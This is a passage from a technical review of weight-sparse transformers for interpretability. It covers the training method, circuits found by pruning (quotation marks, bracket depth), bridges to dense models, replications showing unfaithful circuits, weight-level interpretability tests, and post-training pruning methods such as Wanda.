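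The limit applies to biases and token embeddings as well, and every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The one deliberate exception is a dense table that adds a number to each output score based only on the latest token. This table holds the frequencies of token pairs, so the sparse weights do not have to store them.

The number of nonzero weights falls linearly from all of them to the target. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues found it better to spread this decrease over 80% of training. They also multiply the learning rate by 1/√L0, so it grows by a factor of about 32 when L0 falls by a factor of 1,000, as it does in the sparsest models. Without this change, gradually lowering L0 brought no benefit. They also keep at least four nonzero weights in each neuron and attention channel, which reduces the number of neurons that never fire. They suspect that this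 minimum also keeps some useless neurons alive and makes randomly chosen neurons look less monosemantic. In their comparison, an older method that learns which weights to keep through a smooth approximation of L0 had a slightly higher loss than theirs at every level of sparsity.

AbsTopK, a version of TopK, keeps only the largest quarter of activations, by absolute value, at several points in the attention and MLP layers. These include the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The stream itself is a sum of many such writes, so it is rarely zero anywhere.

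### Searching for the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to compare models, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one task, the model must choose between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string. In another, it must choose between ".add" and "+=" to follow a variable name, and the correct choice depends on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

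The search for a circuit works on nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a layer's read from or write to a single residual channel. Each node i has a mask parameter τ_i. If τ_i is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise its activation stays at its average value. The model's weights do not change. Training adjusts only the masks, to minimize

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

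where c sets the price of a node. Gradient descent cannot use the on/off mask directly, because a step function is flat almost everywhere. The method therefore computes the output with the true step but uses the slope of a smooth curve when it calculates gradients. After this training, a search over the number of nodes finds the circuit that just reaches a task loss of 0.15. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the correct token, while guessing between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69.

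The masks are the same for every prompt and every token position, so a circuit has to handle the whole task. The averages come from the general training data, which makes the test stricter, because averages over task examples would preserve whatever those examples share and the circuit would not have to compute it. Gao and colleagues also avoided the common practice of swapping activations between paired prompts. Both prompts in a set-or-string pair use the same variable name, so a swap would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

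Learning the masks produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. But tuning the procedure's settings took 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. The procedure also rescales and shifts the pruned model's output scores, because these are often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this step is justified in general.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

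The main comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than the dense model's, and the ratio was similar at every task loss the researchers tried. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so by this test the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. However, the replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* questions whether the circuits match what the full model computes.

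Some of the 16-fold difference may come from how the study counts edges. Pruning removes nodes but keeps every nonzero weight between the nodes that remain. Twenty channels that feed twenty neurons have 400 edges in a dense model, even if most hardly matter, and far fewer in a sparse one. Pruning individual edges as well might narrow the gap, and Gao and colleagues say this would be ideal.

A later post from the project, *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, compares the sparse models' circuits with a well-known 2022 circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. The 2022 circuit contains more than two dozen whole attention heads of 64 channels each and leaves out the MLP layers. The sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The post acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the 2022 work explained an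 existing model, while the new circuits come from models trained to be interpretable.

In the sparse models, lowering L0 at a fixed total size makes circuits smaller but pretraining loss worse. Widening the model at a fixed L0 improves both. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider model has more possible positions for the nonzero weights, and the choice of positions carries information. Choosing one million positions out of 10 million takes about 4.7 million bits, and choosing them out of 100 million takes about 8.1 million. By Adler and Shavit's counting argument, the extra bits allow the architecture to compute more functions. Each neuron and channel also has fewer connections in the wider model, which is consistent with the smaller circuits.

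Longer training did not have the same effect. More training data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Circuit size is only a proxy for understanding, so Gao and colleagues also chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand. The smallest determines how to end a string and has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

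It uses one attention head. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then averages the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. The circuit works as follows:

1. The token embeddings put opening single quotes and opening double quotes on separate residual channels.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds positively to both kinds of quote. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
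3. In a later attention layer, the first neuron's output provides the key and the second neuron's output provides the value.
4. The last token has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the text. A positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative one a closing single quote.

This description accounts for all nine edges if both neurons read both quote channels. Four edges then lead into the neurons, two lead out of them, two lead into the attention head as key and value, and one leads out of it. The query needs no edge because it is a constant. In the full model the query varies slightly. Fixing it raised the loss on the training data by 0.000026 nats, while setting the head's output to zero raised it by 0.000147 nats.

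The two neurons, the key and query channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses about a fifth of those edges. Gao and colleagues infer from this small total that one could have found the circuit by following the weights, without any task data. On ordinary Python code, the channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. But they picked this channel as a good example, and some of the circuit's other nodes are not monosemantic outside the task.

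### A circuit that measures bracket depth

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in a layer 2 attention head adds them up. The head's query is close to zero, so it attends to all tokens equally and averages this sum over the whole text. It writes the average to a single residual channel, where the magnitude of the value represents nesting depth.

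An attention head in layer 4 applies a threshold to this size. It has an attention sink, a learned term that absorbs attention when no token matches the query strongly enough. When the depth value is large enough to overcome the sink, the head writes to a channel that makes the double bracket more likely.

Averaging is a poor way to count, as a small example shows. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the circuit chooses a double bracket when the average exceeds 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit wrongly chooses a single bracket. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, two brackets in, say, 12 tokens average 0.17, and the circuit wrongly chooses a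 double bracket.

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and found them in the unpruned model. On long nested lists, the errors tracked the shrinking activation of the depth channel. Correct predictions about inputs not used to find the circuit are among the strongest evidence for a mechanism, stronger than showing that the pruned model still performs the task. Dense models of similar capability also failed on the long lists, which suggests that they use a similar average, though different mechanisms could produce the same errors.

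This account is incomplete. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more. They also removed some parts by hand. An attention layer after the first head writes to the same depth channel. Its output closely tracks the first head's and seems mainly to amplify the signal. Replacing that output with a rescaled copy of the first head's raised the loss by 0.0007 nats, while removing it raised the loss by 0.004. Gao and colleagues consider this redundancy harmless, but they warn that merging nodes in this way can hide superposition.

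Researchers only partly understand the circuit for a version of the set-or-string task in which the variable is always called "current". One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and copies the type forward. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

### How weight sparsity and activation sparsity affect each other

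Gao and colleagues found that models with sparser weights also have sparser activations in the residual stream, even though no step in training sets those activations to zero. They measured the sparsity of the activations by kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large.

Kurtosis could rise without any change in how many features are active. As calculated earlier, a feature that equals +a or −a 5% of the time, and zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of 20, as does a channel that carries only that feature. If a rotation mixes ten such features equally into every channel, each channel's kurtosis falls to about 4.7, even though the features are active just as often. Higher kurtosis is therefore consistent with features lining up with channels, which a limit on connections should encourage. It does not show that the model represents fewer features on each input or that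 it has stopped using superposition.

Adding an explicit limit on activations to weight sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but beyond some point, tighter limits made it worse. The default of one active unit in four is mild compared with one nonzero weight in 1,000. A tight limit may hurt because it discards features the model needs on inputs where many are present, though the experiments did not test this explanation.

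The limits can also partly substitute for each other. With sparse weights, Gao and colleagues could allow more active units before features became polysemantic. This makes sense if each limit blocks a different way of mixing features. A limit on active units does little to stop one neuron from serving two features that rarely occur together, but a limit on connections discourages this. Gao and colleagues suggest, by analogy, that running only a few experts per token might allow more nonzero weights before computations overlap.

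Sparser weights did not improve every measure of interpretability. A node is easier to explain if all that matters is whether it is on or off. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced the activation of every node in a circuit with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold, and measured the task loss. They tuned the values gradually, starting from ordinary activations and ending with a hard step. Many circuits still worked. The results were noisy, but among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones generally tolerated the change better. Among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights tolerated it better, so reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but also makes their nodes harder to reduce to on/off values.

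The bracket circuit suggests a possible reason. Its depth channel takes three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. A model with more connections could use a separate on/off channel for each case, but using one channel at different strengths may save weights when connections are few. If so, some of the complexity removed from the connections moves into the sizes of the activations, which edge counts don't measure.

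### What stays distributed

Even the clean circuits contain small distributed codes. Three channels carry the opening bracket, and two attention layers write its nesting depth. In circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models.

They offer two explanations. A little superposition among small groups of nodes may be worth the weights it uses, even when very few weights can be nonzero. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while large sparse autoencoders have millions of latents. A model with too few channels would have to share them however sparse its weights are. Widening the models further could help distinguish the two explanations, because it should remove the sharing only if lack of width causes it. The published experiments do not settle which explanation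 is right.

*An ambitious vision for interpretability* says that random neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits, and Gao and colleagues describe randomly selected nodes as "somewhat interpretable". Small circuits for 20 chosen tasks therefore do not show that a person could interpret the whole model in the same way.

### Bridges to dense models

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense model with the same number of layers and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The encoder is a linear map followed by AbsTopK, and the decoder is linear. A bridge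 is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's channels, so the connections between latents are the sparse model's own sparse weights.

Training adds three terms to the usual loss. One penalizes errors in translating activations in either direction. The other two penalize differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid models, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP sublayers, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to build a model by taking each sublayer from one model or the other. Training covers only hybrids that switch models once.

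To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues edited one channel of a sparse model and transferred the edit to a four-layer dense model. They measured how the channel's activation differs between two versions of a prompt, multiplied the difference by the decoder's direction for that channel, and added the result to the dense model's activations. A strength parameter between 0 and 1 controlled the size of the edit.

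In one test, the channel represented the type of quotation mark. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the edit moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of producing a single quote rose steeply. In the other test, the channel was strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", and the edit moved the channel towards its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

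These results show that some directions from the sparse model have the expected effect in the dense one. They are weaker evidence that the two models perform the same steps, because the dense model could use the same information through a different circuit. Tokens that are hard for sparse models are mostly hard for dense ones too, which gives some support for similar computation. The correlation between sparse and dense models' losses on individual tokens is about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random starts. Gao and colleagues call the work on bridges preliminary.

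### Compute cost and attempts to scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. When only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, ordinary matrix multiplication does about 1,000 multiplications for each one that affects the result.

Skipping the zeros is difficult because they follow no regular pattern. Tensor Cores, the fastest units on a modern GPU, work on solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100 they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The slower units can skip zeros, and they became the better choice when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. But training also needs gradients for the zero weights, to determine which should become nonzero again, and computing these gradients requires multiplying two dense matrices.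 Training also starts with a dense model and removes weights gradually, which adds more computation. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they argue that even specialized hardware could not make irregular sparsity as efficient as dense computation, because it would have to fetch and route each weight separately.

Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect anyone to train frontier models this way. They mainly hope for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, from whose recurring circuits researchers could learn what to look for in larger models. They also propose using bridges to study a large model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* sets a nearer goal of an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1.

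Progress towards these goals has been limited. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists this limit and the amount of compute required as open difficulties.

One response is to start from a trained dense model, as Yan and colleagues did with their sparse version of GPT-2 Small. Making and retraining it took 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for a weight-sparse model they trained to a similar loss. Both have about 27 million nonzero weights. This method saves training text for anyone who already has the dense model, but the 20.6 million tokens don't include the text used to train GPT-2.

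On two tasks, circuits from the two models were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the weight-sparse model hardly hurt performance or even improved it, so pruning had not isolated the parts the model relied on. The comparison is only a loose test of the original method, because about a third of the weights were nonzero, hundreds of times the share in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and the weight-sparse model had no activation sparsity.

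A related method, which makes attention sparse instead of the weights, has been scaled to models with 7 billion parameters. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took trained models and reduced the number of earlier tokens each attention head reads from. Each pair of tokens has a gate that opens with a probability that depends on their query and key, and a closed gate blocks all information flow between them. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a target.

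GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of possible connections between tokens active, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 for the original model. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% active, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25. Circuits for specific tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The gates open and close depending on the input, so this method is closer to activation sparsity than to weight sparsity. It simplifies the routes between tokens but does not limit how many features share an MLP neuron or a residual channel.

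## Tests of whether weight-sparse circuits are faithful and their weights interpretable

Gao and colleagues' small circuits are evidence about their models only if a pruned circuit works the way the full model does. Jacob Drori tested this in February 2026 in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication for Anthropic's fellowship programme. He reproduced most of the original result but also found several ways in which the circuits misrepresent the model.

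### A replication on three language tasks

Drori trained two-layer transformers on a collection of simple English stories. One was dense, with 128 residual channels and 1.4 million weights. Three were sparse, with 1,024 to 4,096 channels and 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. Pruning followed the original algorithm closely, on three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** After "when leo ran to the beach,", the model must choose "he".
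- **Indirect objects.** After "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", it must choose "her", because the pronoun refers to the first name.
- **Question marks.** It must end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less. This supports the direction of the original finding but not its size, because Drori counted nodes instead of edges and did not give the models equal numbers of nonzero weights.

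The circuits also looked interpretable. In one circuit for question marks, an attention head reads a value that is positive for words such as "do" and "why" and negative for pronouns. The head attends more to earlier tokens, so "do you" gives a positive total and "you do" gives a negative one. This is a sensible way to recognize a question, but Drori suspects the account is incomplete because attention only roughly declines with position.

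### Four signs of unfaithful circuits

In the first test, Drori used a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which "when" had to follow a prompt with a female name (as in "when rita went to the woods, when") and "is" had to follow a prompt with a male one. The stories don't follow this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that typically gave the required word a probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss.

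The difference between 10 and 30 nodes is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is very few for a behaviour the model never learned. Selecting the right nodes can itself produce much of the behaviour. A model with 20,000 nodes has more than 10^96 subsets of 30, and training the masks in effect searches these subsets for one that produces the desired output. Drori cites earlier studies in which similar masks made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. The size of a circuit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how small a circuit the same search finds for a nonsense task in the same model.

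The second sign is that a circuit for the pronoun task gets the right answer while leaving out the step in which the model finds the name. In the full model, one head in the second layer attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit includes this head but none of its query or key channels, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value channels it keeps are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. Mean ablation would not necessarily prevent this omission, because constant queries and keys also give every token the same score.

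Third, some nodes behave differently once the rest of the network is gone. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer node, indirect objects | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output, indirect objects | Shows the gender of the first name at the last token | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
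| MLP output, question marks | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not distinguish questions at the end of a sentence |

The first example is the mildest because male names give the higher value in both the original and pruned nodes, so a later layer could read the same distinction from either. In the other two, the pruned node carries information that the original node lacks at the position where the circuit needs it. Anyone who labelled those nodes from the circuit would describe the full model incorrectly.

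The fourth test used prompts slightly different from those used for pruning. In the indirect-object prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules give the same answers: matching the pronoun to the first name's gender, or choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, jose urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

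The full sparse model, with 3,072 channels, gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must mostly use something like the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random starts and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had isolated the second rule. The model may also contain a weak version of that rule, which would fit its lower score on those prompts. Even so, a circuit with only the second rule wrongly predicts the model's behaviour, and the explanation a researcher gets should not depend on the random start.

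### How zero ablation and normalization help a circuit

Gao and colleagues' method holds excluded nodes at their average activation, but Drori set them to zero because this usually produced much smaller circuits at the same loss. The failures above are therefore not direct evidence of how often Gao and colleagues' circuits fail.

Zero ablation gives the search an extra way to adjust the output. Suppose one neuron adds about 5 to the score for "she" on every prompt and another subtracts about 5, so they cancel. If a circuit keeps the first and sets the second to zero, the score rises by about 5 on every prompt, although neither neuron carries any information about the prompt. Mean ablation would leave the second neuron's contribution at about −5, so the two would still cancel. Drori's pronoun circuit contains MLP outputs with no connections from earlier nodes in the circuit, so they serve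 only as constants.

In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. But a commenter on the post reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments, so its effect on size seems to depend on the setting.

A different ablation method can also reduce circuit size without any change to the model. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), replace each excluded component with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and find smaller and more accurate circuits than earlier ablation methods did. This is a reasonable way to estimate how well a model could do without a component, but circuit sizes are comparable only when the ablation method is the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness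 Metrics are not Robust* (2024), had already found that faithfulness scores change greatly with seemingly minor details of the ablation.

Pruned circuits can also use normalization as a shortcut. Before a transformer computes its output scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Pruning removes most contributions to the stream, which shrinks the divisor and amplifies what remains. Suppose 100 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer, and the divisor is 20. The normalized signal is 10/20, or 0.5. A circuit that keeps only four of these nodes has a total of 0.4, but if the divisor falls to 0.8, the normalized signal is still 0.5.

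To block this, Drori recorded the divisors from the full model and used them in the pruned one. In the example, the four nodes would then give a signal of 0.02. As expected, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. But freezing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, circuits from the model with 3,072 channels did better, while those from the model with 1,024 channels did worse. Drori had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so unlucky settings may explain part of this mixed result. The original procedure also rescaled the output scores, which could amplify a small signal in much the same way.

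### Causal scrubbing and what the original paper conceded

Gao and colleagues had already listed the definition of faithfulness as a limitation. Their standard of comparison was causal scrubbing, a method that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats an explanation as a claim about which activations one could exchange without changing the model's behaviour, and then makes the exchanges. Applied to a circuit, it has two requirements:

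1. If two values of a node supposedly mean the same thing, exchanging them must not affect performance.
2. If a node is supposedly irrelevant, replacing its activation with the one it has on some other, randomly chosen text must not affect performance.

The circuits do not fully meet either requirement. Only some passed the on/off test described earlier, which is related to the first requirement. Early results suggested that the second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

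If a node outside the circuit varies between −2 and 2, mean ablation holds it at 0, so the circuit runs without the node's usual variation. Scrubbing instead gives the node a value of −2 or 2 from an unrelated text, and the circuit has to work despite the disturbance. This difference matters especially for distributed representations. If features outside the circuit overlap with features inside it, the full model has to handle the interference, but mean ablation removes most of it from the test.

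Gao and colleagues argued that the loss of rigour was tolerable. Mean ablation can put a network into a state it never reaches on real text, but they expected this to hurt performance much more often than it helps, and so to make circuits look worse. That is plausible for an arbitrary set of ablated nodes, but the pruning algorithm searches for sets that keep the loss low, so it can find the rare cases in which an unnatural state helps. Drori's nonsense task is an example, at least with zero ablation.

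Their other safeguard, ablating the circuit itself, shows that the model needs the circuit's nodes. It doesn't show that those nodes do the same thing in the full model as in the circuit, or that the circuit is complete. In a related check, Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then counted how many of the top ones, say 20, were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations with no obvious meaning and may only keep the activations in their normal range, so Drori was not convinced that this is the right measure.

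### Ablating subsets chosen at random or by an adversary

A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition proposed a harder test. The pruning described above ablates every excluded node at once, so the search can exclude nodes that matter individually but whose effects cancel. If one node adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it by 3.

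A faithful circuit should also work when only some of the excluded nodes are ablated. With 1,000 excluded nodes there are 2^1000 subsets, so a test has to sample them at random or let an adversary search for the most damaging ones. According to the commenter, either approach would also remove the need to freeze the normalization. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise on particular inputs, so it needs limits, such as having to choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of texts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) uses random and adversarial ablations in parameter decomposition for the same reason. If two components can be removed together but not separately, the method should count both as important.

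Drori suggests choosing a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits. Full causal scrubbing may be too strict a measure. Drori also expects methods that do not choose a circuit by directly minimizing its loss to be less prone to these problems, but did not test any.

Circuits found in other kinds of models can also be unfaithful. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. Two of them, including the well-known 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects, failed to behave like the model on those inputs.

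Drori says the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and are weak evidence about whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. Some of the original evidence still stands, because an artefact of pruning would not easily explain why the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model. The average over 20 tasks is now in doubt, since the researchers studied only three circuits by hand.

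### Testing one weight at a time

If pruning is the problem, one alternative is to study the intact model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, asked whether a person could describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model was trained to handle. Their automated procedure works as follows:

1. Set one nonzero weight to zero and run the model on a large sample of text. Record how much the average loss changes and where the predictions change most.
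2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a short Python function that decides from nearby tokens whether the weight should matter at a given position.
3. Score each rule by switching the weight back on only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not.
4. Score the best rule again on text that the language model has not seen.

Let L be the normal loss, L_off the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, and L_rule the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies. Then

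recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / (L_off − L).

The inverse score uses the same formula with the weight active only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The procedure accepts a rule if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25 and it applies to no more than half of all positions. A rule that picked 40% of positions at random would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, so it would fail both score thresholds.

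In the Python model of Gao and colleagues, for example, one weight in a middle MLP layer is described by the rule "the token is 'import' or 'from'". Setting it to zero changes the loss by 0.00042 nats. Restoring it only on those two words recovers all of this change, and restoring it everywhere else recovers none. In one of Drori's sparse models, a weight for the word "as" has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. The weight helps on "as" and does slight harm elsewhere, which is what interference in a single weight would look like.

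A weight can pass just because the sample of text happens to suit its rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored every weight on ten separate samples of unseen text and counted it as robustly interpretable only if its score was above the threshold and confidently above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Training text | Weights | Robustly interpretable share of nonzero weights |
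|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Python code | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori | Simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori | Simple stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | General text | Dense | 0.4% |

The study's abstracts report higher shares for sparse models than the robust rates, so these figures must rest on a looser standard. One abstract gives 12–31%, and the ICML version gives 17–35%, with 5–9% for dense models. The ICML figures are consistent with a single check on unseen text. A few percent of weights in dense models pass that check, but almost none pass under repeated sampling. When the text changed, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, but only 47% did in Pythia-70M, so about half of the apparent differences between its weights were noise.

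The two models from Drori provide the fairest comparison because they share the same training text and the same code. The share of weights that are robustly interpretable is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. All of Drori's models have between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights, so the dense model is not simply spreading its computation over vastly more weights.

The ranking of the four networks is more reliable than the absolute percentages. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the percentages by up to 30 points, with stronger models finding more interpretable weights, but the ranking stayed the same. It also stayed the same at every threshold and every number of candidate rules tested.

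### What the other weights might be doing

At least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no robust description. Some of them probably have a clear role that the rules cannot express. For example, one weight in the circuit that closes quotation marks keeps the model from predicting a closing quote while a string is still open. For this weight, rules limited to the current token scored −0.98 at best, because a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string. Rules that could look back up to eight tokens reached 0.83. Even these rules would fail to describe a weight that depends on a longer context or on whether a phrase refers to a person.

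Other weights have effects too small to measure. Effects on the loss range from about a thousandth of a nat to less than a millionth, and rules work best for weights with large effects. One neuron in Drori's sparse model has 86 nonzero input weights, 66 of them too weak to analyse. Some weak weights may do nothing useful and be nonzero only because training keeps at least four weights in every neuron. Others may be interference weights, which Transformer Circuits Thread found in large numbers among the connections of a small dense transformer. The remaining weights may serve several unrelated purposes, in which case no short rule would fit. The test does not distinguish these possibilities. Better rules would help with the first group, but the last would mean that some superposition survives even when each neuron has few connections.

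The neuron with 86 inputs also shows that a neuron with one apparent meaning can combine many separate signals, which sparse weights make it possible to list. Its activations suggest that it detects verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Its 20 strongest input weights fall into five groups. Some raise its activation on verbs of speech, some lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", one lowers it on "would" and "could", and the rest respond to punctuation or to particular words. Several of these weights do not pass the threshold individually.

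Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if one also counts the zeros. This is true but adds little, because the training method produces the zeros, which make up more than 98% of the weights in every sparse model here. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. And the procedure can miss redundant weights because it removes only one weight at a time, which has little effect if another weight can replace it.

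## What pruning a trained model does to its features

Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse models with almost all weights at zero. The more common way to get a sparse network is to train a dense one and then remove weights, usually to reduce the memory and compute it needs. This kind of pruning is meant to preserve everything the model can do, unlike the circuit searches described earlier, which keep only what one task needs. If zeros in the weights were enough to separate features, pruned models would be easier to interpret with little extra work.

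### Choosing which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. It works poorly on large language models, where a few channels carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of these channels can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input, measured on a small sample of text. For each output of a layer, Wanda removes the incoming weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged.

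Suppose a neuron has four uncorrelated inputs and must lose two of its weights:

| Input | Weight | Typical size of the input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weights on inputs 3 and 4, which causes a mean squared change in the neuron's output of 1.2² + 2.0² = 5.44. Wanda removes the weights on inputs 1 and 2, which causes a mean squared change of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

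Wanda ignores correlations between inputs. If inputs 1 and 2 were always equal, the effects of removing the two weights would mostly cancel, and the change would be only 0.2² = 0.04. SparseGPT, a slower method, accounts for these correlations and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. In LLaMA-65B, Wanda lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Wanda and SparseGPT are both designed to keep each layer's output close to the original. The better they do this, the less the activations change, and the less reason there is to expect the pruned model to represent its features differently.

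### Interpretable units in a pruned image classifier

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered two ways pruning might affect interpretability. Removing superfluous weights could expose a simpler underlying function, or it could force the network to compress its concepts into a less readable form. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network.

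A unit counted as interpretable if the parts of an image where it was most active overlapped enough with the parts that people had labelled with a concept, such as a colour, texture or object. The overlap had to be more than 5% of the two areas combined. Among 2,048 units near the end of the network, the number of interpretable units held steady until about 17% of the weights were left, then declined along with accuracy. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those recognized the same concept as before.

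Pruning therefore neither helped nor hurt by this measure until it also damaged performance. The measure is coarse for polysemanticity, because a unit that responds to two unrelated concepts can qualify by matching just one of them.

### Which features survive in language models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to follow individual features through pruning. They removed 20% to 60% of the weights from Gemma 3 1B, and 30% or 50% from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, without retraining. For each version of a model, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of a middle layer, with 64 active latents out of 9,216 to 18,432.

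A latent from the dense model's SAE counted as surviving if it and a latent from the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

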